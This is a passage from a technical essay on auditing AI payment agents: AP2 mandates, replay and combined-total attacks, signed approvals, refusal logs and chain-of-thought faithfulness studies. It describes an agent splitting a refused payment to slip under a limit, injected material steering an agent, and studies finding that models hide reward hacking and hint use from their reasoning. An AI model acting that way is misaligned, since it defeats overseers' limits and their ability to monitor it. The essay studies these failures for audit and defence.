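AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists cards among the first supported methods and leaves real-time bank transfers for later, so suppose that Brandt accepts the company's card. If the treasurer is absent when the agent pays, the process is as follows:

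1. The agent drafts open mandates with her limits and its own public key.
2. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, shows her the mandates and obtains her approval and signature.
3. Brandt later signs a checkout for invoice 3391.
4. The agent writes closed checkout and payment mandates, puts the hash of Brandt's signed checkout in both, and signs them with its own key.
5. Brandt checks the checkout mandates, and the credential provider, which releases the card credential, checks the payment mandates against her limits.
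6. Brandt and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The hash prevents anyone from moving the payment mandate to a different checkout. The checks in step 5 also run outside the vendor's systems, so they are better evidence than the gateway's own record of its decision. In a dispute, the auditor can recompute the hash, repeat the checks on the mandates, and confirm that each receipt refers to the correct closed mandate.

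The auditor should check who signed the open mandate, because AP2 allows verifiers to accept a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list in place of the user's own. If the vendor is that provider, the document described as the treasurer's mandate carries the vendor's signature, and the auditor again has to take the vendor's word for what the treasurer approved.

Even a mandate the treasurer signed herself shows only what she agreed to in advance. AP2 describes verified mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, but here the treasurer saw her limits, not invoice 3391.

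In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. In one of these, which they scored at 7.2 out of 10, an attacker feeds the agent misleading material before it prepares the mandates. Every signature is then valid, even though the user did not want the purchase. They tested their attacks on a system they had built because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available.

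### Replayed and redirected mandates

Like a receipt, a mandate still verifies when someone presents it again. If the agent's request to pay Brandt times out and the agent resends it, Brandt may receive the same valid mandate twice and charge €9,600. An attacker could also copy a mandate from a debugging log and present it to another seller.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, examined this problem in AP2 as it stood in February, before version 0.2. They concluded that the specification did not require verifiers to reject a second use of a mandate, or to confirm at the time of payment that the mandate was meant for that seller. Their own verifier adds both checks:

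- **Context binding:** The mandate contains a hash of the task, agent, seller and permitted scope. The verifier computes the hash again from the actual request and rejects the request if the two differ.
- **Single use:** The mandate contains a random value called a nonce. The verifier stores the nonce the first time it appears and rejects any later request that has it.

The verifier has to look up and store the nonce in one indivisible step, or two copies that arrive together could both pass. It can delete the nonce after the mandate expires, so it does not have to keep one for every past payment.

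In simulated attacks, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attempts, while the new verifier stopped all of them. When Lan and colleagues tested the two added checks separately, each stopped a different kind of attack. The new verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions per second. Its perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the first verifier lacked exactly the checks needed to stop these attacks. The experiment does not show how many real payment companies omit those checks.

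Version 0.2 added defences against replay. Aviv and colleagues require verifiers to accept each closed mandate only once. They allow an agent to use an open mandate for several purchases only if the mandate's recurrence and budget rules permit it and the total stays within the limits.

### Three payments of €4,800

Single use does not enforce a combined total. Suppose that on 19 March the agent pays three different invoices from listed suppliers:

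| Time | Payment | Within €5,000? | Total for the day | Within €12,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | €4,800 | Yes | €4,800 | Yes |
| 11:30 | €4,800 | Yes | €9,600 | Yes |
| 15:45 | €4,800 | Yes | €14,400 | No, €2,400 over |

Each payment has its own nonce, its own valid signatures and an acceptable amount. A verifier that considers them one at a time will approve all three. To notice the breach, it must hold:

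- the treasurer's grant, including the daily limit;
- every payment under that grant on 19 March, through any gateway, card or second agent;
- the rules for counting, such as the time zone in which the day begins and whether a returned payment still counts.

If one of the three receipts is missing, the auditor will find a total of €9,600 and no breach. Each supplier sees only its own €4,800. The bank sees every payment from the account but does not know the treasurer's limit unless she has told it.

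The problem gets worse when the payments agent delegates to other agents. Suppose the treasurer's limit is €12,000 a day, and the payments agent gives two other agents €12,000 a day each. Each grant passes a comparison with the treasurer's because neither exceeds her limit, but together the two agents can spend €24,000 a day. To prevent this, the payments agent could give each of them €6,000, or all the agents could draw on one shared total. Checking each grant against the treasurer's does not show that either arrangement is in place.

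AP2 makes the agent partly responsible for this. Under the specification, the agent must not present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection of the previous attempt. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that a similar rule is meant to prevent double spending. But the specification also treats any agent that uses a language model as a potential attacker. A corrupted agent could ignore the rule, so the credential provider must keep its own running total of spending. If the agent can use cards from two providers, each provider will see only part of the spending.

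According to its documentation, Farigate, a commercial gateway that verifies AP2 mandates, records budget and recurrence limits as evidence, but enforcing them across several payments is still on its roadmap. An auditor could find the €12,000 limit in such a record and wrongly assume that the gateway had applied it.

### Two requests at once

A running total can also fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has already paid €4,800 on 19 March and sends the other two payments simultaneously:

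| Step | First request | Second request | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of €4,800 | | €4,800 |
| 2 | | Reads a total of €4,800 | €4,800 |
| 3 | Calculates €9,600, passes and pays | | €9,600 |
| 4 | | Calculates €9,600, passes and pays | €14,400 |

If the gateway then saves the total that each request calculated, its own record will show €9,600. The action receipts may reveal the error, because both will list €4,800 as the amount the agent had already paid that day, when the second should list €9,600.

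The solution is to reserve the money before paying. The gateway checks the limit and adds the new amount to the total in one indivisible step, so the second request sees €9,600 and fails. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, build their protocol around this kind of reservation. They are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, and their paper describes a design without reporting any measurements. A payment goes through these steps:

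1. The system writes out the exact payment in a fixed format and hashes it. The hash covers the payer, the payee, the destination account, the amount, the currency, the invoice and the period of validity, among other fields.
2. It compares the payment with the company's current record of who may act, and with the agent's own grant.
3. It reserves the amount against the remaining limit.
4. If the rules require a person's approval, it obtains that approval for the exact hash and then checks the payment again.
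5. It issues a credential that the agent can use once, for that payment only, within seconds or minutes.
6. Software at the point of payment computes the hash again from the actual payment order, compares the two, and uses up the credential.

In Blackburn and colleagues' example, an agent with $5,000 left of its monthly limit proposes two $4,000 payments at the same moment. The system handles the reservations one after the other, so one succeeds and the other fails because too little of the limit remains.

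The system should also hold a reservation until the bank answers. If the bank does not answer, the payment may or may not have gone through, and Blackburn and colleagues require the software to find out before it tries again. But they also allow reservations to expire, and if one expired while the outcome was unknown, the agent could spend the same capacity twice.

The protocol records a grant separately from whether it is still valid. The record never changes, and any amendment or withdrawal is added as a new entry linked to the old one. For routine payments, a verifier may rely on a signed copy of the grant's current status. The copy can be no older than the shorter of two limits, one for the payment's level of risk and one set by company policy. If these were 12 hours and 4 hours, a verifier could miss Brandt's removal for up to 4 hours. Riskier payments, such as those to a new payee,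 need a live check of the grant's status.

All this works only for payments that pass through the system. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that not all existing bank and card interfaces accept its credentials, so each interface needs its own integration. The auditor also has to trust ChainIT's keys and status service, and Blackburn and colleagues list a compromise of these as a remaining risk.

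The three designs compare as follows:

| | Delegation Receipt Protocol | AP2 | Provable Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the grant | The user's signature | The user's signature, or a trusted agent provider's | An authorised person's grant, recorded in ChainIT's system |
| Agent's own key | Not among the grant's defined fields | Named in open mandates | Listed in the agent's registration |
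| Money limits | No field for an amount | Per payment and overall | Per payment and overall |
| Combined total | Not tracked | Needs a verifier that keeps count | Reserved before payment |
| Grants to a second agent | Allowed if strictly narrower | Outside the specification | Allowed only if the grant permits it |
| Ending a grant early | Signed revocation in a log | Specification recommends a short expiry | New linked entry, with a status check before payment |
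| Evidence so far | Draft and open-source software | Sample code and outside security studies | Design paper |

For the treasurer, AP2 and Provable Authority fit better than the Delegation Receipt Protocol because they can express her spending limits. A daily limit at the bank would probably be her cheapest protection, as long as the agent can't spend from any other account.

### Named approvers and signed approvals

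Suppose the vendor's rules require the company's finance director to approve payments to Brandt, and receipt 212 contains the field "approved_by: finance director". This is only the gateway's statement, like the other names in a receipt, and the finance director may never have seen the invoice. Toraman states that a receipt is not a claim that a named approver authorised the exact action before it ran. He treats that as a separate claim, which can fail even when the receipt is valid.

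A separate approval is stronger evidence if the finance director uses her own key to sign a hash of the exact payment. If a fraudster changes Brandt's account number after she approves the invoice, the altered payment has a different hash and no longer matches her approval. A receipt containing only her name would not reveal the change, because the gateway could copy the name onto the altered payment. Blackburn and colleagues point out that European payment rules already require the code that authenticates a payment to depend on the amount and the payee. Their own hash also covers the other important details.

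The auditor would need to check several things about the approval:

- The public key belongs to the finance director, according to the company's own records.
- The hash matches the payment order that the bank received.
- An outside timestamp shows that the approval existed before the payment.
- Nobody has used the same approval for another payment.
- The finance director had authority to approve a payment of this kind.

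The last check matters because, as Blackburn and colleagues put it, "approval cannot cure a lack of authority." In their example, an agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment proposes to pay $50,000 to a new supplier. The company requires two authorised people to approve the same hash. Their approvals permit only that payment, and the agent's limit for the next one is still $5,000. A single approval can cover a batch of payments only if it is tied to each payment in the batch.

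The approval and the receipt may come from systems that format the same payment differently and therefore produce different hashes. Toraman has proposed a companion standard for matching them, in which both parties compute an "action digest" in the same way, one from the approval and the other from the attempted action. Matching digests connect the two records, but the auditor still has to verify the approver's signature and authority.

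Under Nelson's protocol, an agent that needs to do something beyond its permissions may stop and ask the user to sign a grant for that one action. The draft warns that a vendor could send so many of these requests that the user approves them without reading. Those signatures would still be valid, so a valid signature cannot show whether the user understood the request or was under pressure to sign it.

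### Power to bind the company

Every signature in the chain may be valid even if the treasurer had no authority to make the grant. The company's rules might let her pay suppliers but forbid her to delegate payments to software, or require a second officer to sign any delegation. A verifier with only her public key cannot detect that she lacked this authority.

Blackburn and colleagues address this problem by keeping a versioned record of who may act for the company, for what purpose, up to what amount, and with whose agreement. In their example, the company's governing body lets its finance director approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000, and separately permits her to delegate a much smaller authority to an agent. An auditor can then check whether the director had the power to grant the agent its authority. But the auditor still has to establish that the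 governing body adopted the record and had the power to do so, which may require board minutes, the company's articles or an entry in a public register.

People's keys can also keep working after they change jobs. Nelson allows a grant to include a hash of the user's roles and permissions at the time of signing. If the treasurer left her post on 5 March, a verifier given her current roles and permissions would find that the hash no longer matched. By default, it would still permit the payment and only request a new authorisation. The company can set it to block the payment instead, which seems safer for a grant that lets software spend money.

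The law may also hold a company to a transaction outside the signed grant. In many legal systems, a company can be bound by someone it allowed to appear authorised, if the other party reasonably relied on that appearance. If Brandt delivered the tools and had no reason to know about the treasurer's list, it might be entitled to keep the €4,800 even though the agent had no authority to pay. The treasurer's company would then have to recover its loss from the vendor, and the signed grant would be evidence of the limits the vendor had agreed to enforce.

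## Did the recorded action happen, and did a refusal hold?

The treasurer may have authorised a payment that never reached the supplier. On 16 March, the agent asks to pay €3,200 to Keller Metals, another supplier on her list. The gateway sends the order, and that afternoon the bank rejects it because Keller has closed the account. No single party sees every stage:

| Stage | Who can attest to it | The Keller payment |
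|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent and the gateway | 10:02:10: the agent asks the gateway to pay |
| Permitted | The gateway | 10:02:11: the gateway finds the payment within the limits |
| Dispatched | The gateway, and the bank if the order arrives | 10:02:12: the gateway sends the order |
| Accepted by the receiving service | The bank | 10:02:13: the bank acknowledges the order; 16:40: it rejects it |
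| Effective in the world | Keller's bank, or Keller | Never |

The gateway has first-hand knowledge of the payment only up to the dispatch. After that, it can only repeat what the bank tells it.

In Toraman's format, the gateway would issue one receipt marked ALLOWED and then another marked EXECUTED. Toraman defines EXECUTED as a record that the gateway dispatched the action or attempted to, without distinguishing between them, so the second receipt doesn't show that the payment was completed, despite its label. According to Toraman, the gateway in the reference implementation reports EXECUTED for a dispatch it authorised, "never for an outcome it witnessed".

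None of the format's seven verdicts fits what the bank did at 16:40. BLOCKED means the gateway refused, FAILED means something went wrong at the gateway, and ROLLED_BACK means the issuer says it has compensated for the action. DEFERRED and SIMULATED don't apply. The bank's rejection belongs in a separate signed document, for which Toraman has not yet defined a format. The chain therefore stays valid and ends with EXECUTED. An auditor who adds up the EXECUTED receipts will count €3,200 that never left the account. Sahu's format has the same problem, since a gateway that wrote its receipt at 10:02:13 would have recorded a success.

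The opposite mistake is to treat an invocation error as proof that the action had no effect, which Schrock warns against in *Action Evidence Boundary*. For example, if the connection drops just after the bank receives an order, the gateway could record an error even though the bank pays.

An auditor with only the gateway's receipts should therefore not report that Keller was paid, or that it wasn't. Toraman gives her four more careful answers:

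- **NOT_CLAIMED:** The issuer made no claim on the point.
- **NOT_PROVIDED:** Someone may have made a claim, but she has no acceptable evidence of it.
- **NOT_APPLICABLE:** The point does not arise for this action.
- **INDETERMINATE:** She has evidence, but it does not settle the question.

If she asks the vendor for the bank's answer and gets nothing, her result is NOT_PROVIDED. She can't conclude from this that the bank never paid.

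### Joining the records by hash

To follow the Keller payment, the auditor has to collect records from people who use different systems. A shared action hash helps her match them. Each party hashes the same description of the payment (payer, payee, account, amount and invoice) and attaches the hash to its own signed record:

| Record | Signer | Content | Action hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Finance director | Approves the payment | 7c41... |
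| Execution record | Gateway | Sent the order at 10:02:12 | 7c41... |
| Outside confirmation | Bank | Rejected the order at 16:40 | 7c41... |

All three hashes match, but Keller has received nothing. The match shows only that the records concern the same description of a payment. If a fraudster had changed the account number on the invoice before the finance director saw it, the hashes would still match, but the records would describe a payment to the fraudster's account. Toraman forbids verifiers from treating equal hashes as evidence that anyone authorised the action.

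The auditor should also find out whether the bank computed the hash itself. If the vendor put it in the order's reference field and the bank copied it back, the hash still links the two records, but the bank has not compared it with the payment details.

The identifier in Farley's format leaves out the amount and the payee, so two different payments can have matching identifiers. In *The NOA Action Digest*, Toraman (2026) instead derives the hash from inputs that include the approval record, a commitment to the payment details, the permission to execute and a single-use random value. Two otherwise identical payments of €3,200 would then have different hashes, because each has its own permission and random value.

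Hashes made under different rules cannot be compared. *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes fixed definitions for each type of action, listing the details that every hash must cover.

If the auditor doesn't recognise the rule behind a hash, she should report the comparison as indeterminate, because she hasn't shown whether the records concern the same action or different ones. In an independent test reported on 27 July 2026, a program returned "indeterminate" for two records that were supposed to match, because it had no published example of how one party computed its hash. Toraman defends the result, arguing that a program that defaulted to a match there could not be trusted on the harder cases.

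### Payments on a public ledger

The strongest outside confirmation is one that the auditor can look up without asking the vendor, the payee or any intermediary. Toraman's settlement proposal does this for tokens on a public ledger. It uses ERC-3009, a standard for transfers in which the payer signs an instruction containing a 32-byte identifier of the payer's choice. If the company paid a supplier in such tokens, the process would be as follows:

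1. The finance director approves the exact payment, and the system issues a single-use permission containing a random value.
2. The vendor's software hashes the action digest together with the ledger's number, the token's address, the payer's address and the random value. The result is the identifier.
3. The holder of the payer's key signs a transfer that includes the identifier.
4. The token contract, a program that runs on the ledger, checks the signature, moves the tokens, and publishes the payer's address and the identifier.
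5. The auditor computes the identifier again from the approval documents and looks for it on the ledger through her own connection.

An intermediary cannot change the identifier without invalidating the payer's signature, and the contract accepts each identifier only once from the same payer.

After finding the identifier, the auditor must check the recipient and amount of the transfer in the same transaction against the approval. The published entry includes neither, so a dishonest vendor with the payer's key could attach the approved identifier to a transfer to itself. The auditor must also take the ledger and the token from the approval, not from the vendor's report. Otherwise the vendor could create a worthless token, "pay" the supplier with it, and point her to a genuine entry.

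An auditor can more simply query the contract to check whether an identifier has been used, but the result can mislead her because, in at least one major deployment, cancelling a transfer sets the same marker as completing it. To confirm that a transfer happened, she needs the published entry, a successful transaction and a matching transfer of tokens.

Toraman allows only one positive result, for a settlement that the verifier has matched and confirmed with its own ledger data, and has no result for a payment that did not happen. If the auditor finds no entry, she can report that the payment had not settled by a certain block, but she can rule out a later settlement only once the transfer's validity period has ended. A ledger can also reverse recent entries, so *Categorical Settlement Attestation Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026) includes a PENDING_FINALITY state alongside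 SETTLED and REVERSED. Toraman lets the auditor decide how many later blocks to require before accepting an entry.

A positive result still has limits:

- It does not show that the supplier delivered anything. The ledger has no record of what the payment was for.
- It does not rule out other payments. Someone with the payer's key could choose another identifier and send more money, which would be gone even though it could never earn a positive result under this approval.
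- It depends on the auditor's connection to the ledger. If she relies on a dishonest server, the software will not notice.

There is also little evidence that the scheme works in practice. On 14 August 2026, Toraman submitted three signed transfers to a payment intermediary on a test network, one of them with an identifier made this way. The intermediary treated them alike, but it refused all three because the account was empty, so the test never reached settlement.

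For bank payments, the auditor can use the bank's own statement instead, as she could for the payments of 12 March. Dogru (2026) points out in *Cedulon* that comparing an internal ledger with an outside statement is an old control that double-entry bookkeeping made routine. For the Keller payment, the statement would show no debit. *Cedulon* lists the reverse case, a settled payment with no receipt, as a threat that can arise without an attacker.

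### Moving a crate

Physical actions are harder to verify because there is no ledger to check. Suppose a supplier's warehouse agent tells a robot to move crate 17 to loading bay 4. The robot's controller reports success because the arm completed its programmed movements, but the crate slipped from the grip and is still on the floor.

Even if the controller's report is honest and its signature valid, it is evidence about the arm, while the customer wants to know what happened to the crate. Toraman treats the controller's report and the physical result as separate claims and does not accept motor readings alone as an observation of the object. A statement about the physical result would need an identified witness, a named method, a time window and a test chosen before the action.

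The test might be that the scanner at bay 4 reads the crate's tag between 14:00 and 14:10. Setting this test in advance stops the warehouse from searching its sensors afterwards for one that happens to support its account. But the tag could have fallen off and reached the bay without the crate. A camera would help, but someone has to own it, keep it working and decide what the picture shows. At most, Toraman would allow the claim that the evidence proves completion "to the stated policy", with the policy named.

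If the controller reports success but the camera shows the crate on the floor, the verifier should report both claims and the conflict between them rather than choose the one with the better signature.

### Checking what the agent says it did

Many users never look at a receipt. The treasurer is more likely to read a message from the agent, such as "I have paid all three invoices". But a language model can report an action that never happened, misreport a result or present a guess as a fact.

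Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested whether receipts can catch such errors. In the system, NABAOS, the software around the model runs each tool and then creates a receipt with the number of results, key facts such as names and prices, and hashes of the input and output. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the signing key. It must label each claim in its answer as a direct result, an inference or something else, and cite a receipt. A program then checks the claims against the receipts.

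Basu built 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 had correct answers, and the other 1,200 had one of six kinds of error, with 200 scenarios for each:

| Error in the agent's answer | Detected |
|---|---|
| Cites a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Says that a tool found nothing when it found something | 91.3% |
| Gives a wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
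| Gives a wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Presents an inference as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Cites a web page that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, false alarms on 4% of the correct answers, and a delay of about 12 milliseconds. The best alternative, a classifier using features of the answer, detected 68% with 10% false alarms. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers detected 45%.

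These figures need some caution. The six groups are the same size, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is about 87%. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of scenarios out of 200, so they may be averages of some other kind. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because Basu created each false tool call by inserting an identifier that matched no receipt, which is what the checking program checks for. A real agent might write "I have paid Keller" without citing anything. The program would then mark the claim as unsupported, without showing that it was false.

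The trust assumption matters more for an auditor. NABAOS authenticates its receipts with HMAC, a keyed hash, and the operator holds the secret key. The model cannot forge a receipt, but the operator can, and so could any outsider given the key to check one. The system therefore protects the treasurer from forgery by the vendor's model, but not by the vendor itself.

The printed formula also omits the number of results and the key facts from the authenticated data, although according to the text the authentication code covers the number. Someone could change "3 results" to "5" in a stored receipt, and the code would still match. The hash of the full output would reveal the change only if somebody had kept the output.

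The checks also cannot correct a tool that returns false data. Basu found that 98.7% of the claims in the highest category of trust were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned false data. If the bank's software had wrongly returned a confirmation that Keller had the money, the agent's claim "I have paid Keller" would pass the checks.

### Kinds of refusal

A gateway can do more than allow or refuse a request. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies a system that checks each action before it runs and chooses one of five decisions. Other formats divide the possibilities differently:

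| What the gateway does | AARM | Farley | Toraman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the request through | Allow | allow | ALLOWED |
| Refuses it | Deny | deny | BLOCKED |
| Changes it | Modify | No separate value | No separate value |
| Suspends it for lack of information | Defer | No separate value | DEFERRED |
| Asks for further authorisation | Step-up | require_approval | DEFERRED |
| Limits the number of requests | No separate value | rate_limit | No separate value |

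These differences affect how an auditor counts refusals. A payment waiting for the finance director's approval has neither gone through nor failed, and the auditor needs a later receipt to learn what happened to it. If a gateway changes a request for €7,500 into one for €5,000, the auditor needs records of both requests, which will have different action hashes.

AARM also distinguishes the reasons for a decision. It always blocks forbidden actions, such as deleting a company's production database. It may block a permitted action because of what came before, as when an agent reads customer data and then tries to email someone outside the company. It may allow an action that it would normally refuse, such as deleting records, if the user has asked for it. If the context is unclear, it defers the decision. An auditor who wants to repeat such a decision needs the earlier actions and the user's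 request, as well as the written rules.

Farley has a separate "restraint" receipt with an optional label for the source of a refusal. The label "policy-block" means that an outside rule stopped the agent, and "agent-refusal" means that the agent declined on its own. The gateway can record a policy block directly because it enforced the rule. If the agent decided not to pay, it may never have sent a request, and the gateway would then have to rely on what the agent's software reported. The signature covers both labels equally, but "agent-refusal" is usually weaker evidence. A vendor might also prefer that label because it makes the agent look careful.

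### A refused payment that returns in two parts

On 23 March, the agent asks to pay €7,500 to Lindner Pumps, a listed supplier, for invoice 1180. The gateway refuses because the limit is €5,000 a payment. The agent then tries again:

| Time | Request | Decision | Paid that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:20 | €7,500 to Lindner, invoice 1180 | Refused | €0 |
| 09:21 | €3,750 to Lindner, invoice 1180 | Allowed | €3,750 |
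| 09:22 | €3,750 to Lindner, invoice 1180 | Allowed | €7,500 |

Lindner receives the full €7,500 within two minutes of the refusal, through later payments that are each below €5,000 and together below the daily limit of €12,000. The refusal receipt is still valid and accurate, because the gateway did refuse that request.

Whether the agent broke the rules depends on what the treasurer meant. If she wanted to limit the damage from a single mistaken transfer, two smaller payments may be acceptable. If she wanted a person to look at every invoice above €5,000, the agent has defeated the purpose of the limit. She could prevent this by applying the limit to each invoice, though a supplier could still split the invoice.

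Errico points out that actions can each satisfy a policy while their combination violates it. A gateway that stored the 09:20 refusal could hold the 09:21 request and refer it to the treasurer. But it would probably miss the connection if it stored only the current session and the agent came back the next morning, or if the agent sent the second half through another gateway.

The auditor has to search by supplier and invoice number rather than by action hash, because €7,500 and €3,750 give different hashes. Farley's identifier includes the time, so even an identical request one minute later would have a different identifier.

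To find out whether the refusal held, she should look for any payment to Lindner after 09:20, including one made by card or by an employee using the bank's website. The gateway's receipts cannot rule out a payment that bypassed the gateway. Schrock therefore requires anyone who deploys such a control to state which routes it covers. Even if the bank's full statement shows no payment, she can report only that none had appeared by the statement's date.

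Refusal receipts are still worth keeping. Mih argues that a record containing only successes cannot prove that the controls ever worked. A file with 2,000 approved payments and no refusals might come from a well-behaved agent or from a gateway that approves everything.

The auditor can distinguish these cases by testing the gateway. *Refusal Transparency* (2026) proposes a record of deliberate attacks on a system. Each entry describes the attack, the rule that should stop it, and the outcome, either "refused" or "unexpected_pass". For the treasurer's gateway, one test could be a payment of €7,500, and a better one would also include the two payments of €3,750. The sample record's attestation is labelled "self". If the vendor runs its own tests, it can leave out the ones it expects to fail, so the auditor should choose some of the tests herself.

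### One result for every request

Someone could also delete embarrassing refusals, or record only the requests that turned out well. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) addresses this by requiring every logged request to have exactly one result. The proposal covers systems that generate content such as images, and Kamimura cites the Grok incident of January 2026 as the motivation. By Kamimura's account, Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working, and outsiders could not check that claim.

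The system must log an ATTEMPT before it begins any safety check. It later logs DENY, GENERATE or ERROR, with the identifier of the attempt. The totals must then satisfy this equation:

ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR

The same rule would work for payments, with a completed dispatch in place of GENERATE. Suppose the gateway handles ten requests, of which it dispatches seven, refuses two and loses one to an error. The equation holds, since 10 = 2 + 7 + 1. The table shows what happens if someone tampers with the log:

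| Change | Requests | Results | Does the rule reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a refusal but keep the request | 10 | 9 | Yes, one request has no result |
| Delete a request but keep its result | 9 | 10 | Yes, one result has no request |
| Add a refusal to a request that went through | 10 | 11 | Yes, one request has two results |
| Delete one request's result and add a second result to another | 10 | 10 | Only if the auditor matches the identifiers |
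| Delete a request together with its result | 9 | 9 | No |
| Record a dispatched payment as a refusal | 10 | 10 | No |
| Handle an eleventh request without logging it | 10 | 10 | No |

A request may also lack a result simply because a person is still reviewing it. Kamimura asks operators to document how long a result should take. Without such a deadline, the vendor could describe an awkward request as "in progress" for months.

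The auditor can detect a deleted pair if an outside party holds a recent checkpoint, but she needs evidence from the bank to detect a false refusal or an unlogged payment. Kamimura's earlier version stated that logging requests first "prevents" selective logging, while version 04 claims only that it makes some selective logging detectable.

The log of the Lindner payment would also pass. It has three requests and three results (one refusal and two dispatches), and Lindner received its €7,500.

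## Do the recorded reasons show why the agent acted?

The treasurer wants to know why the agent split the Lindner invoice after the gateway refused it. Perhaps it was working around the €5,000 limit, or perhaps it took the refusal as a request to pay in instalments. A receipt can carry three kinds of reason:

| Kind of reason | Who writes it | Example from 23 March | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
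| Reason code | The gateway | 09:20: refused, OVER_PAYMENT_LIMIT | Whether the rule gives that result |
| Justification | The agent, for a reader | "I paid invoice 1180 in two instalments because it was overdue." | Whether the facts in it are true |
| Chain of thought | The model inside the agent, before it acts | "The limit is 5,000. Two payments of 3,750 would each pass." | Whether it fits what the agent then did |

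As with the rest of a receipt, the signature fixes the wording of all three but doesn't make them true.

The reason code is the only recorded reason that the auditor can, in principle, work out for herself, much as she can rerun a decision in AgentBound. For the 09:20 request, she needs the amount, the limit and the version of the rule in force. For the Brandt payment, she also needs the supplier list and the day's running total. A correct code can still be incomplete, because a gateway that stops at the first broken rule won't report a second one.

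She cannot reliably repeat the calculation if the gateway used a language model to judge whether a payment looked suspicious, since the model's output may differ next time. Even a reproducible code explains only the gateway's decision. The payments at 09:21 and 09:22 were each within the limits, so WITHIN_LIMITS is the right code for both, whatever led the agent to request them.

An auditor who wants the agent's own reasons has to look at text that a model wrote, and she may have trouble getting it. A chain of thought tends to include the instructions and payment details that Toraman keeps out of receipts, so the receipt would probably contain only a hash of it. If the model runs on another company's servers, the vendor may have received only a summary of the reasoning. The vendor's signature then lets the auditor check only that the summary hasn't been changed since it was signed.

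### True reasons that explain nothing

A stated reason is faithful if it is one of the factors that produced the action. A reason can be true without being faithful. Suppose the agent pays Brandt before Keller because Brandt is at the top of the queue, but writes that it chose Brandt because the invoice was due. That reason is unfaithful even if the invoice was due. To find out whether the queue mattered, someone has to put Keller at the top and see whether the agent pays Keller first. If it does, and its reasoning never mentions the queue, the reasoning leaves out a factor that decided the outcome.

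Researchers run essentially this test on multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure on 12 models whose weights are publicly available:

1. The model answers a question with four options. Suppose it chooses B.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, say C.
3. If the model now chooses C, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
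4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influential hints that the reasoning acknowledges. If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 25 of them, the rate is 25%.

That was the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran an earlier version of the test. Young reports that in their results DeepSeek-R1 reached 39%, and that unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning. An auditor therefore shouldn't take length as a sign that the reasoning is faithful. Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, where a model learns in training to exploit a flaw in how it earns its score. Training made the models rely more on hints that let them do this, but their reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

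Young's own rates are higher. Across 498 questions, hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged 69.7% of them. The models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relation to their size. The type of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
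| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

If the same pattern holds for agents at work, it is inconvenient for an auditor, because a leaked answer key would be most likely to appear in the reasoning, while an earlier payment to Brandt or a senior person who seemed to want the payment made would be least likely to appear.

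### How much do the percentages mean?

The two studies got different results for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in 2025 and 74.8% in Young's test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement.

The measured rate depends heavily on the judge. Young also scored the same cases with a program that first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three language models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. The increase is probably because reasoning often mentions the professor without conceding that the professor's view settled the answer, and a phrase search counts the mention. An auditor who searches a chain of thought for "limit" would have the same problem.

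Young's third step may also make the models look worse than they are. Some would have switched to C without a hint because their answers vary, so they had no influence to acknowledge.

The gap between reasoning and final answers is more useful for deciding which records to keep. Using keywords, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That seems too strong, because the prompt asked them to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Even so, if the vendor keeps the agent's message to the treasurer and discards the chain of thought, it will probably discard most of the acknowledgements too.

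### GPT-6 Astra

These experiments measure what models leave out when they are not told to hide anything. A model that can control its reasoning text could leave out more. Monitorability is the extent to which someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

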